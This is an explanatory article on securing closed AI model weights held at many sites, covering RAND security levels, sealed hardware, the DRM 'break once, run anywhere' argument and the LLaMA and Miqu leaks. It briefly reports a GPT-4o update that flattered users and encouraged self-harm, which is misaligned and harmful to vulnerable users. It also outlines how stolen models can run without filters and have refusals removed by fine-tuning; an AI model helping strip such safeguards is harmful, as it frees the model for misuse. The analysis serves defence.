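# Break once, run anywhere: protecting AI model weights held at many sites

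## Model weights, deployment sites and the people who might steal them

Model weight security is the branch of computer security concerned with protecting trained AI models from theft. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training on text, images and other data. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and the machines to run them can use the model without being monitored by the developer or paying to train it. Most developers of the strongest models therefore keep the weights private and sell only access to the model. But serving millions of customers still requires keeping copies of the weights at many sites, and a thief could steal the model from any one of them.

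### The file

During training, software feeds the model one example after another, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The final weights store what the model has learned to do, from translation to programming. Much of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

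Developers of closed models seldom publish file sizes, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, gives a fair idea. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which should take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. The difference is presumably overhead from the number format and some parts that need more precision. An external hard drive from an electronics shop can hold the whole download. Some closed models are larger. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, quotes the head of xAI as putting Grok-5 at 6 trillion parameters (another word for weights), twice the count for Grok-3 and Grok-4. Those would take up 3 terabytes at four bits each, or 6 terabytes at eight bits.

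A thief may not need to copy a model's weights in full. Models still perform decently with their weights rounded to four bits, so RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker will copy only the rounded version. RAND adds that, for some designs, even a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

Running a model's weights also takes its architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together), inference code (the program that carries out the arithmetic) and chips with enough memory. K3's architecture has 93 layers, nearly all of them split into 896 "experts", of which the model selects 16 for any given piece of text. These three requirements are modest obstacles for a capable thief. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and many employees have to know it anyway. Free inference programs exist for common designs,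 though an unusual one would take some engineering. The page for K3 lists a commercially available Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible.

Running a model costs far less than training one. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The figures are old, but a gap of this kind explains much of the appeal of stealing weights.

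### The places that hold it

Theft is a problem only for closed models, which the British defense think tank RUSI (2026) defines as models that people can reach only through controlled interfaces. Guarding a copy of the weights is pointless once the developer has published them, as Moonshot AI did.

Someone who uses a closed model normally sends a request over the internet to a data center, where the developer or a cloud company runs the weights, and gets text back. The weights stay in the data center. The model can instead run at the customer's site, which RAND calls on-premises deployment. RAND counts this among five environments in which weights need protection, alongside training, research, the developer's internal use and the public network service. In an on-premises deployment, the customer hires the guards and its staff can open the server rack.

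A deployment site is any place that stores or runs a usable copy of the weights under one set of physical and administrative controls. A data center with ten thousand chips and hundreds of copies of the same model counts as one site if the same guards and administrators control access to all of them. A single server in a bank's basement also counts as one. A place that holds only an encrypted backup is not a site if the key is kept elsewhere, because the copy is not usable without it.

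### How a customer can run weights it cannot read

Sealed hardware also relies on separating the file from its key. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt the file before it can compute with it, and anyone with full control of the machine can then normally copy the contents from memory. Sealed hardware, which the industry calls confidential computing or a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this with a protected area built into the processor. Data is readable inside the area and encrypted outside it, and even the machine's operating system should be unable to read the data inside.

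For a developer who wants to run weights on a customer's machine, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the encrypted file. The customer can copy it at will, since without the key it is noise.
2. The customer's machine starts up, and the processor creates a fresh pair of keys inside the protected area, one public and one private. It then issues a signed statement of what chip it is, what software it has loaded and what its public key is. This is attestation. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer put into the chip, so the owner should not be able to forge it.
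3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the software with the approved version. If both are in order, the server locks the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it over.
4. Only the protected area holds the matching private key, so only there can the weights come out of encryption. The approved code runs them and passes out the answers.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes a product that works along these lines. The customer buys a Dell server with an exact specification, including eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and gives Google its identification numbers. A Google technician installs the software on site, and the models then run inside confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the hardware isolates from the rest of the server. This isolation has to cover the AI chips as well as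 the main processor. Another Google Cloud service combines Intel's technology with NVIDIA's to do this.

Attestation in the Gemini product continues after startup. According to Google Cloud, if the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes. A thief who stole the whole server would therefore get little use from it. The shutdown would not protect weights that someone had already extracted in readable form.

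RAND recommends generating the key to the weights inside the protected area and never letting it leave, which is stricter than the procedure above. It also recommends that the code running there be fixed and audited in advance, that this code be unable to output anything except the model's responses, and that the hardware resist physical attack. This last condition is the most important one when the potential thief owns the building, but according to RAND, AI chips did not meet it in 2024.

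### Extraction, distillation and misuse

Extraction means obtaining the weights themselves in a form that runs outside the protected site, whether by hacking a server or by bribing an engineer. RAND uses "model extraction" more narrowly, to mean working out the weights from the model's answers to many queries. Researchers have used this method to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These tables are a small part of each model and translate between pieces of text and the model's internal numbers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover an entire model this way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

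In distillation, someone with ordinary access to a model collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them, without taking the weights. The new model has different weights, and it has the original's abilities only to the extent that the answers conveyed them. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack, but it requires no break-in, so the number of deployment sites matters little.

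People can also misuse a model by getting hold of a working account. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that in April of that year an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began a limited release. The group could use the model, but the essay does not report that anyone obtained the weights. This difference matters because a developer can cut off an account but cannot disable a copied file.

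### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts potential thieves into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources available for a single operation. It matches these with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers up to OC3. The levels are cumulative, so the last column of the table gives only a few of the measures that each one adds.

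| Class and level | Typical attackers | Means for one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Restricted and logged access; multifactor login |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside penetration tests |
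| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central storage locations; staff reach the weights only through interfaces that hinder copying |
| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; sealed hardware |
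| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices; armed guards |

The higher levels are defined more cautiously. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

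The RAND report's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is best read as a summary of informed opinion, and RAND says it does not aim to set a standard.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organization, nevertheless kept the attacker classes unchanged and added a parallel set of levels for the know-how behind the models, such as training methods and architectures. Know-how needs its own levels because people carry it in their heads as well as in documents and can reveal it in a conversation at a party, whereas a developer can confine weights to guarded servers. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen know-how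 is worth little to someone without the computing power and engineers to apply it, while a stolen weight file provides a working model immediately.

Developers do not announce which level they have reached, so it is hard to establish. The best available figures are estimates by people who follow the companies closely. One comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group of about 40 people working to make SL5 possible. Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. Some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out.

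About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at broadly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, which is allowing only approved programs to run. It says Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but that these limits fall short of SL4 because they are enforced by the network rather than the hardware. If both estimates are about right, the industry moved up about one level in a year, and its defenses should stop most criminals but not a capable state that makes a serious attempt.

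Even optimistic plans put SL5 some years away. Thiergart wanted developers to have the option within three years, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of 43 controls, aims for 2028 or 2029. These estimates and targets mostly concern systems that developers run or commission themselves. A customer's machine room has different guards and administrators, so it would need its own assessment.

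## The argument that one break is enough

A rating such as SL3 applies to one system, but a developer that keeps weights at twenty deployment sites also needs to know how safe the model is across all of them. A short argument suggests that the model is at best as safe as the weakest site.

1. Every site holds an equivalent copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes the usual pattern: companies spread the work of answering requests over rented chips, shared data centers and distant locations, and the model file stays unchanged across millions of requests. Copies may differ in their rounding or carry fingerprints (hidden marks that show which copy leaked), but any of them would satisfy a thief. The section "Where frontier model weights are held today" looks at how many such sites exist and which models they hold.
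2. A copy taken from any site works elsewhere. Sealed hardware makes the weights harder to take, but it does not make a stolen copy any less useful. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that once a developer installs a model on customers' machines, a fully working copy can get out of the protected area, and the hardware can do nothing about misuse after that. The paper proposes building a usage control into the model itself. "Ways to make a single break less likely or less damaging" considers whether measures of this kind could make the premise false.
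3. Once taken, a copy cannot be recalled. The developer has no access to the thief's server. According to *CloakLM*, a competitor could reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. "Why an extracted copy cannot be recalled" tests this premise, partly against past leaks of AI models.
4. So the weights stay secret only if every site holds for as long as the secret matters. Three later sections examine how demanding this condition is: "How leakage probability grows with the number of sites", "Whether sites fail separately or together" and "How a model's value changes the effort to steal it".

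If the three premises are true, a single extraction leaks the weights, however well the other nineteen sites are protected. But the premises don't establish how likely an extraction is. Even fifty sites could all go a decade without one if each were secure enough. The reasoning comes from copy protection, where nobody had to calculate the odds very carefully because strangers had millions of copies.

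### Origins in copy protection

Software companies ran into the problem when cheap home computers created a mass market around 1980, as the security researcher Ross Anderson describes in a textbook chapter, *Copyright and DRM* (2020). Companies wrote programs that checked for a valid license before running. Hobbyists used a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) to find the checks, deleted them, and competed to put unprotected versions online as soon as possible after a launch. Once one hobbyist had done this, everybody else could use the unprotected version without having to remove the checks themselves.

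The remedy, according to *Copyright and DRM*, was to keep some critical code where customers could not copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on the vendor's own servers. Since the early 2010s, the software industry has largely run programs itself and sold subscriptions to them. Developers of closed AI models started out by running their models themselves too, but they lose some of that protection with every copy of the weights they install on a customer's premises.

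The phrase "break once, run everywhere", or BORE, was in use by May 1999, when two inventors filed a Microsoft patent application on protecting downloaded films, music and programs. The resulting patent, Venkatesan and Yacobi (2004), *Passive and active software objects containing bore resistant watermarking*, introduces the phrase with "what we refer to as". This suggests that they or their colleagues coined it, though someone else may have used it earlier. The variant with "anywhere" appears in Anderson (2003), *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, which traces it to what seems to have been an internal Microsoft joke. In the joke, a "Trusted Operating Root Architecture" would stop the "Break Once Run Anywhere" attack. The initials spell TORA BORA, the name of the Afghan caves where American forces had recently hunted Osama bin Laden. By July 2002, when Anderson attended a talk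 at Microsoft Research, the slogan had become "BORE-resistance".

The patent itself deals with hidden marks that tell a computer to demand a license before it plays a film. If the film contains a single mark, a pirate who finds it can cut it out, and the resulting copy plays on every machine, as do copies of that copy. Venkatesan and Yacobi proposed hiding many marks in each film and giving each PC the key to find only one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 marks. A pirate who breaks into one PC learns one key and can remove one mark, so the copy now plays freely on about 0.1% of PCs. To free it for everyone, the pirate has to collect nearly all the keys, and because nothing on a PC shows which key it contains, many of the break-ins will turn up duplicates. The patent estimates that the number of PCs to break would exceed the number of marks by a factor of at least 10 to 100, which here means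 10,000 or more. (If each key is equally common, collecting the full set of 1,000 takes about 7,500 break-ins on average, so the estimate is a little high but reasonable.)

This method makes one break worth very little, but only if every player checks for the mark and acts on it. A thief who runs stolen weights on a private server can use software without the check.

### The darknet paper

The best-known statement of the argument came from four Microsoft employees in 2002, writing in a personal capacity. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from copying CDs for friends to file-sharing programs. They started from three assumptions:

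- Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
- Users will copy objects if it is possible and interesting to do so.
- High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

The first assumption implies that every protection system will leak popular content, either because some users, perhaps experts, defeat the protection or because the content gets out before anyone applies it. The other two assumptions imply that the leaked copies will then spread, so most people who get an illicit copy never have to break the protection themselves.

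Biddle and colleagues applied this to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that lets a customer play a film or song without being able to pass on a usable copy. A DRM system delivers encrypted content with a license. It then has to prevent the customer from removing the encryption, cloning the player onto another machine or getting around the license terms. They assume that attackers will defeat individual players, whether the protection is in hardware or software, but that the effects of some breaks will spread further than others.

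They call the bad case "break-once, break everywhere", or BOBE. A system is BOBE-weak if a break on one player also works on the others of its class, and BOBE-strong if the knowledge gained from breaking one player doesn't help break the rest. They judged that most commercial systems had BOBE weaknesses.

The slogan "break everywhere" is about an attack method spreading, while "run everywhere" is about stolen content spreading. A system can be very good at preventing an attack from being reused and still do nothing to stop the content from being used elsewhere once it is stolen.

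### Single-site breaks and general breaks

The same distinction applies to model weights. A single-site break opens one site but might not work at others, while a general break, once found, works on every site of the same design.

A program called DeCSS removed the Content Scrambling System, the encryption on commercial DVDs, and anyone with the program could unlock their own discs. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Biddle and colleagues treat the encryption system as a model case of BOBE-weakness. They note that the break came very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. Other DRM systems had lasted for months or years, but they mostly protected content that few people wanted and that was also available unprotected, so their survival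 is weak evidence of their strength.

General breaks can also be very cheap. *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (2005), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes an expensive Sony scheme for copy-proof CDs that people defeated in 2002 by writing on the rim of the disc with a marker pen.

Suppose engineers fix all this. Every player gets its own keys, and opening one reveals nothing useful about any other. A hacker spends a month on one player and extracts one film. The method won't work on the neighbor's player, but the neighbor doesn't need it, because the hacker can give them a copy of the film.

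This point came up in September 2002 in a cryptography mailing list discussion of Palladium, Microsoft's plan to build a protected area into ordinary PCs. Palladium had much in common with today's sealed hardware, including attestation. Peter Biddle, first author of the darknet paper, had been working on Palladium since 1997 and had said that compromised secrets should not lead to a BORE attack. The pseudonymous Nomen Nescio (2002), in *Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*, asked how this could be true, since content decrypted on one broken machine "can indeed run everywhere".

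In reply, Biddle (2002) narrowed the claim in *Re: Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*. Palladium resisted "break once, run anywhere" attacks only for "a unique secret protected by a unique key on a given machine", so hacking one machine would not reveal the secrets on another. Giving each machine its own key does not protect data that many machines hold, because "Now rather than hand off the keys, you hand off the data." Biddle also did not think the machines would be unbreakable. A message from the previous month, *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium* (2002), says that Palladium moves the problem into hardware without completely removing it.

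A bank card fits the narrower claim well. The chip on each card holds secret keys for one account. A thief who extracts them can spend one person's money until the bank cancels the card, and learns nothing about anyone else's keys. Even with a laboratory technique that worked on every card of that model, the thief would have to get hold of each card in turn. A chip that is far from unbreakable therefore still gives good protection if breaking it costs more than the typical account is worth.

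The following table puts the cases side by side.

| | Each site holds a different secret (bank cards) | Every site holds the same secret (a film, model weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site break | One account | The whole secret |
| General break | Every account whose card the thief can reach | The whole secret, plus other secrets behind the same design |

Weights belong in the right-hand column, because a break at a single site already releases everything. The thief doesn't need a general break, though one would be worse for the developer. It would let the thief choose the most convenient site, and it would endanger the next model as well as any other company's models on the same hardware. If an attack on a sealed processor took a week of physical access to each machine, that delay would protect a bank with a million cards in circulation much better than it would protect a developer, whose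 weights could be stolen from one machine in a week.

A key can also be shared by some holders but not all. The darknet paper gives an example from pay television. A satellite company may broadcast to millions of homes under one key, which it has to make available to every customer, while cable companies can more cheaply send separate signals to small groups. Biddle and colleagues observe that a company's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key, so cable companies are safer.

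AI developers can divide up their keys in the same way. With attestation, each machine has its own private key, so a key stolen from one bank's server will not unlock the encrypted file at another bank. This is worth doing, but it does not limit the damage once a thief has the decrypted weights, because all the keys protect the same model.

A single break need not involve hardware. The Dr. Dobb's article lists three ways protected content can get out in readable form: an attack on the encryption, an attack on even one customer's device, or a leak by an employee of the company that made the content. After any of these, people can use the content everywhere. An employee whose job already provides access to an unencrypted copy does not have to defeat the processor.

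### Where the analogy is weak

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to "widely distributed" goods, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. Frontier weights are closer to those secrets. The developer knows who operates each site, and the operators sign contracts and can hire guards. Someone among a million film buyers will have the skill and inclination to copy the film, but there may be no such person at thirty vetted data centers.

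The potential thieves are different too. People who crack films tend to be hobbyists or commercial pirates, whereas frontier weights may also attract the most capable states (RAND's OC5), so it is unclear whether weights are safer than films overall. The 2002 paper could assume that a leak was nearly certain, but that assumption does not carry over to weights, where near-certainty has to be established from the number of sites and the risk at each.

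Another difference is what happens after the leak. The darknet paper says that even sophisticated DRM is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, but that even BOBE-weak systems are highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups. A film studio can tolerate a few students passing a disc around a dormitory. Whether slow sharing also helps an AI developer depends on the harm it fears. It does help if the developer is worried about criminals everywhere getting the model. Biddle and colleagues say a darknet needs "ubiquitous rendering devices", meaning players that ordinary users already own. They also found that file-sharing networks of the time handled songs very well, but that only determined or price-sensitive users would bother to download a film. A model that takes up more than a terabyte and needs a server full of specialized chips should spread more slowly than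 either did.

If the worry is a rival state, it does not help that stolen weights spread slowly, because an intelligence service that steals them has done the damage even if it shares them with nobody. The argument about weights therefore does not require two assumptions that the argument about films does, that users copy things and that they have fast connections.

The history of copy protection may also make the prospects for protecting weights look too bleak. A studio has to show customers the whole film, so any of them can record it during playback, a method that the Dr. Dobb's article calls the "analog hole". An AI developer can sell the use of a model while giving customers only its answers. The nearest equivalent to recording is distillation, which yields only an imitation of the model.

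The type of customer also matters. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to corporations were less threatened, because corporations mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks. A hospital or bank that holds a frontier model on its premises is also unlikely to steal it. But its staff might take a bribe, and its network might be easier to break into than the developer's.

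## Why an extracted copy cannot be recalled

If a bribed employee carries the weights out of a bank's machine room, the developer can cancel the bank's access within minutes of finding out. That may protect the next model, but the stolen copy will keep working. The argument's second and third premises were that a copy taken from one site works elsewhere and that nobody can recall it. Both hold up well, though far fewer places can run a frontier model than can play a film.

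### What a developer can revoke

Revoking a key, a license or a certificate only affects machines that request permission. After a key is revoked, a customer's server that restarts can no longer get it, so the encrypted weights on its disk stay unreadable. License checks work in much the same way. A certificate is the chip manufacturer's signed confirmation that a processor is genuine. If the manufacturer withdraws it, developers can refuse to release keys to that processor.

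These measures prevent future decryption, but a thief with readable weights has nothing left to decrypt and can run them with a program that never contacts the developer. A bank can cancel a stolen card because every payment needs the bank's approval, whereas running a model is only arithmetic and needs no one's approval.

Revocation is still useful. An intruder may have broken into a site without yet obtaining a readable copy of the weights, and a developer who fails to cut off a compromised site might send it the next model.

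A developer cannot recall an extracted copy of its model, just as it cannot recall copies of a model it has published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues think a developer can make a published model much harder to get by no longer offering it, but they see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

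### Removing the refusals

The developer also loses control over what the model will do. Closed models usually run behind filters, separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and a thief can run the copy without them. The copy still contains the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of forbidden requests paired with the desired answers. Fine-tuning needs a tiny fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training.

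Casper and colleagues report that people have already removed the safeguards from thousands of published text models. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer, because the thief would have to teach the model what it never learned. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked fairly well for whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A thief who steals a model that is good at computer security would probably get that ability in full.

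### LLaMA, March 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations. The model came in four versions, with 7 to 65 billion weights. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial license, and Meta decided case by case who would get the files. It is unclear how many people it approved.

A week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from each other's computers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". That statement does not make clear whether the leaker was an approved researcher.

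*Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak, describes how copies soon appeared on the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and how Meta filed takedown requests. The requests had some effect, as GitHub applied a copyright notice dated March 20 (Meta, 2023) to a network of 403 repositories (project folders), most of them users' copies of one original.

But BitTorrent has no central host that could take the file down. Within days, CyberScoop found LLaMA easy to download through various torrents, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. In a letter that June, eleven weeks after the notice, two senators complained that the model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what takedown notices it had sent.

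The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a public copy stays public. It doesn't show much about how hard it is to steal weights from a guarded site, because Meta had sent out readable files and nobody needed to break any encryption. Meta also had limited reason to fight the leak. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research despite it, and that summer Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

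### Miqu, January 2024

The second leak started with a customer of Mistral, a French AI company. To start working quickly with a few selected businesses, Mistral had trained a model on top of Llama 2 and given them copies. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a set of files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and did unusually well on tests, in one case approaching GPT-4, then the leading model.

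Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the source of the copy, blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. The copy carried a hidden watermark. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led the company to the customer, but fingerprints are meant for cases like this.

Mistral does not seem to have tried a takedown. Mensch left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. By then another user had converted them from the rounded format into a fuller one that was easier to train further. Mensch described the model as an old one that the company had distributed "quite openly", so Mistral may not have thought a takedown worth pursuing. The case shows that finding the source of a leak does not bring back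 the copies, but it doesn't show what a takedown could have achieved.

RAND was referring to these two cases when it wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

### Since then

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm another leak of a complete closed model. The closest case is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, criminals used internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang 杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, specifies unfinished model weights. It is unclear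 whose models these were and whether anyone could run them, so this looks like a theft of weights but not of a finished frontier model.

Other incidents in 2026 came close to the weights without reaching them, as far as anyone has reported:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). This was ordinary program code.
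- The outsiders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April got only the use of the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says they guessed its location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.
- In September, American security agencies warned that six China-based firms had copied abilities from leading American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the method was distillation.

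The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model. The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because somebody posted them. A state that took weights for its own use would try to hide the theft, and a developer that noticed might prefer not to announce it.

### Who holds the copy

A stolen copy is hardest to contain once it is posted publicly, but courts and website operators can still get some copies removed. When someone put Twitter's source code on GitHub in 2023, the company got the repository removed and asked for a subpoena. Tech Newsday's *GitHub removes Twitter's source code repository after DCMA request* (2023) says Twitter wanted the uploader's contact details and the history of uploads and downloads. With such records, a company can write to everyone who took the file from that site and sue those who refuse to delete it. This probably discourages casual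 users and respectable businesses. But one site's records do not show who received the file next, and the file can spread again from a single remaining copy.

A criminal who steals weights to sell them has a reason to limit their spread, since every extra copy in circulation lowers the price. Renting out the use of the model might pay better, and a similar market already exists. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes groups that hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access, sometimes with one group breaking in and another handling the sales. A gang that rented out a stolen model could keep the file to itself, but it would need servers that police might trace and seize. Seizing them would shut down the service, but police could not prove that no gang member had a copy elsewhere. A promise to delete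 the file in return for a ransom would be just as hard to check.

The developer is in the best position if the thief is a rival company within reach of the courts. The company has an address, assets and customers, and its employees may talk. A judge can order it to stop using the model, delete every copy and let inspectors in, and the damages could be ruinous. This is about as close to a recall as the developer can get. But an engineer may have kept a private copy, or the rival may already have used the stolen model's answers to train its own model, which would keep the abilities it gained after the stolen copy is deleted. The developer must also first discover and prove the theft. And if the rival is abroad, like the six firms in the September warning, an American court order may be hard to enforce.

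Lawsuits and police raids are of little use against a state that keeps the copy secret, and the developer may never learn of the theft. Secrecy does limit the spread, because an intelligence service that shared the model would lose some of its advantage and risk revealing what it had done. But even if the state is the only new holder, someone else could steal the weights from it, and the developer has no control over how well it protects them.

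The developer cannot be sure that any of these remedies has removed every copy, so the third premise holds. But access to a copy could range from a handful of people to everyone with an internet connection.

### The machines a thief needs

Running a copy also takes suitable hardware, but the smallest version of LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, could fit in the memory of a single high-end gaming card of the time. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had loaded it in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory by March 4, the day after the link appeared.

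Frontier models are far larger. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with one trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes. The table shows the memory needed at three levels of precision and the number of chips needed to hold the weights. The H200, the NVIDIA chip in Google's on-premises product, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips, at least | 32-gigabyte gaming cards, at least |
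|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 15 | 63 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 4 | 16 |

At 16 bits, the thief needs two servers with eight H200s each. At 8 bits, one such server is just enough, and at 4 bits, half a server is. Some models need more, such as Kimi K3, whose 1.56-terabyte download would take up at least twelve H200s.

These are minimum figures, because a running model needs memory for more than its weights. LLaMA's 7 billion weights should occupy 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, so something else presumably used the other 8. Part of that would have been a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which the model would otherwise recompute for each new word. Lin, Pao and colleagues compare this cache to the one in an ordinary processor in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The model's cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.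 Eight H200s holding a trillion weights at 8 bits have only 128 gigabytes left for it, which might be plenty for one person but not for a busy service.

A thief who can tolerate slow output doesn't need AI chips. An ordinary server with a terabyte of normal memory can hold the 4-bit version. The main problem is speed, because the processor has to read the relevant weights from memory for every token it produces. Many large models, including Kimi K3, use only a small part of their weights for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 5%, the processor has to read 25 gigabytes per token. A good server processor can read roughly 500 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 20 tokens, or about 15 words, a second. In practice it would be slower, but one person could still hold a conversation with the model.

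The hardware is thus a weak obstacle for someone who wants a few dangerous answers, but a much greater one for anyone who wants to run the model on a large scale. If eight chips can serve 200 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users needs 40,000 chips. A state that wants thousands of copies searching for software flaws day and night also needs a large number of chips. Large technology companies and rich states have that many, but most criminals and smaller firms do not.

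A criminal group that can spend $1 million on an operation, the upper limit for RAND's OC3, could buy an eight-chip server or rent one for much less. Renting usually leaves payment records, and the cloud company can close the account. Some criminals will use other people's machines instead. In the second Fireworks break-in, Greig reports, the intruders got into the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own workload there. Google's investigators saw hijacked AI accounts run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. But this access lasts only until the victim notices.

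Chips also improve, so more people will be able to run the stolen file each year, although it may be worth much less by the time they can. The copy is permanent, but for some time few people may be able to make full use of a model this large.

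## Where frontier model weights are held today

Developers don't publish lists of the sites that hold their model weights, but product announcements show what kinds of sites these are. Since 2025, they have included customers' own buildings.

### Five kinds of place

The table compares the kinds of place by who controls the machine and whether the developer would notice an attack. The last column is a judgment about the typical case.

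| Place | Who owns the machine | Who can touch it | Who watches it | Would the developer see an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cluster | The developer, or a company it rents from | Its staff and contractors | Its security team | Usually, since it keeps the logs |
| Partner cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company's technicians | Mostly the cloud company | In part; it relies on the partner's reports |
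| Government or classified network | An agency or its contractor | Cleared staff | The agency | Perhaps only if the agency reports it |
| Appliance on a customer's premises | The customer or the vendor | The vendor's technicians and anyone the customer lets into the room | Both, if the machine is online | Some attacks, if the machine is online |
| Consumer device | The buyer | The buyer | Nobody | No |

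The first two kinds overlap, because many of the clusters that developers use belong to a partner. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, describes an Amazon campus with just under a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 AI chips, and says these chips were pivotal to a multi-gigawatt deal with Anthropic. If Amazon's technicians maintain the machines, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice any tampering.

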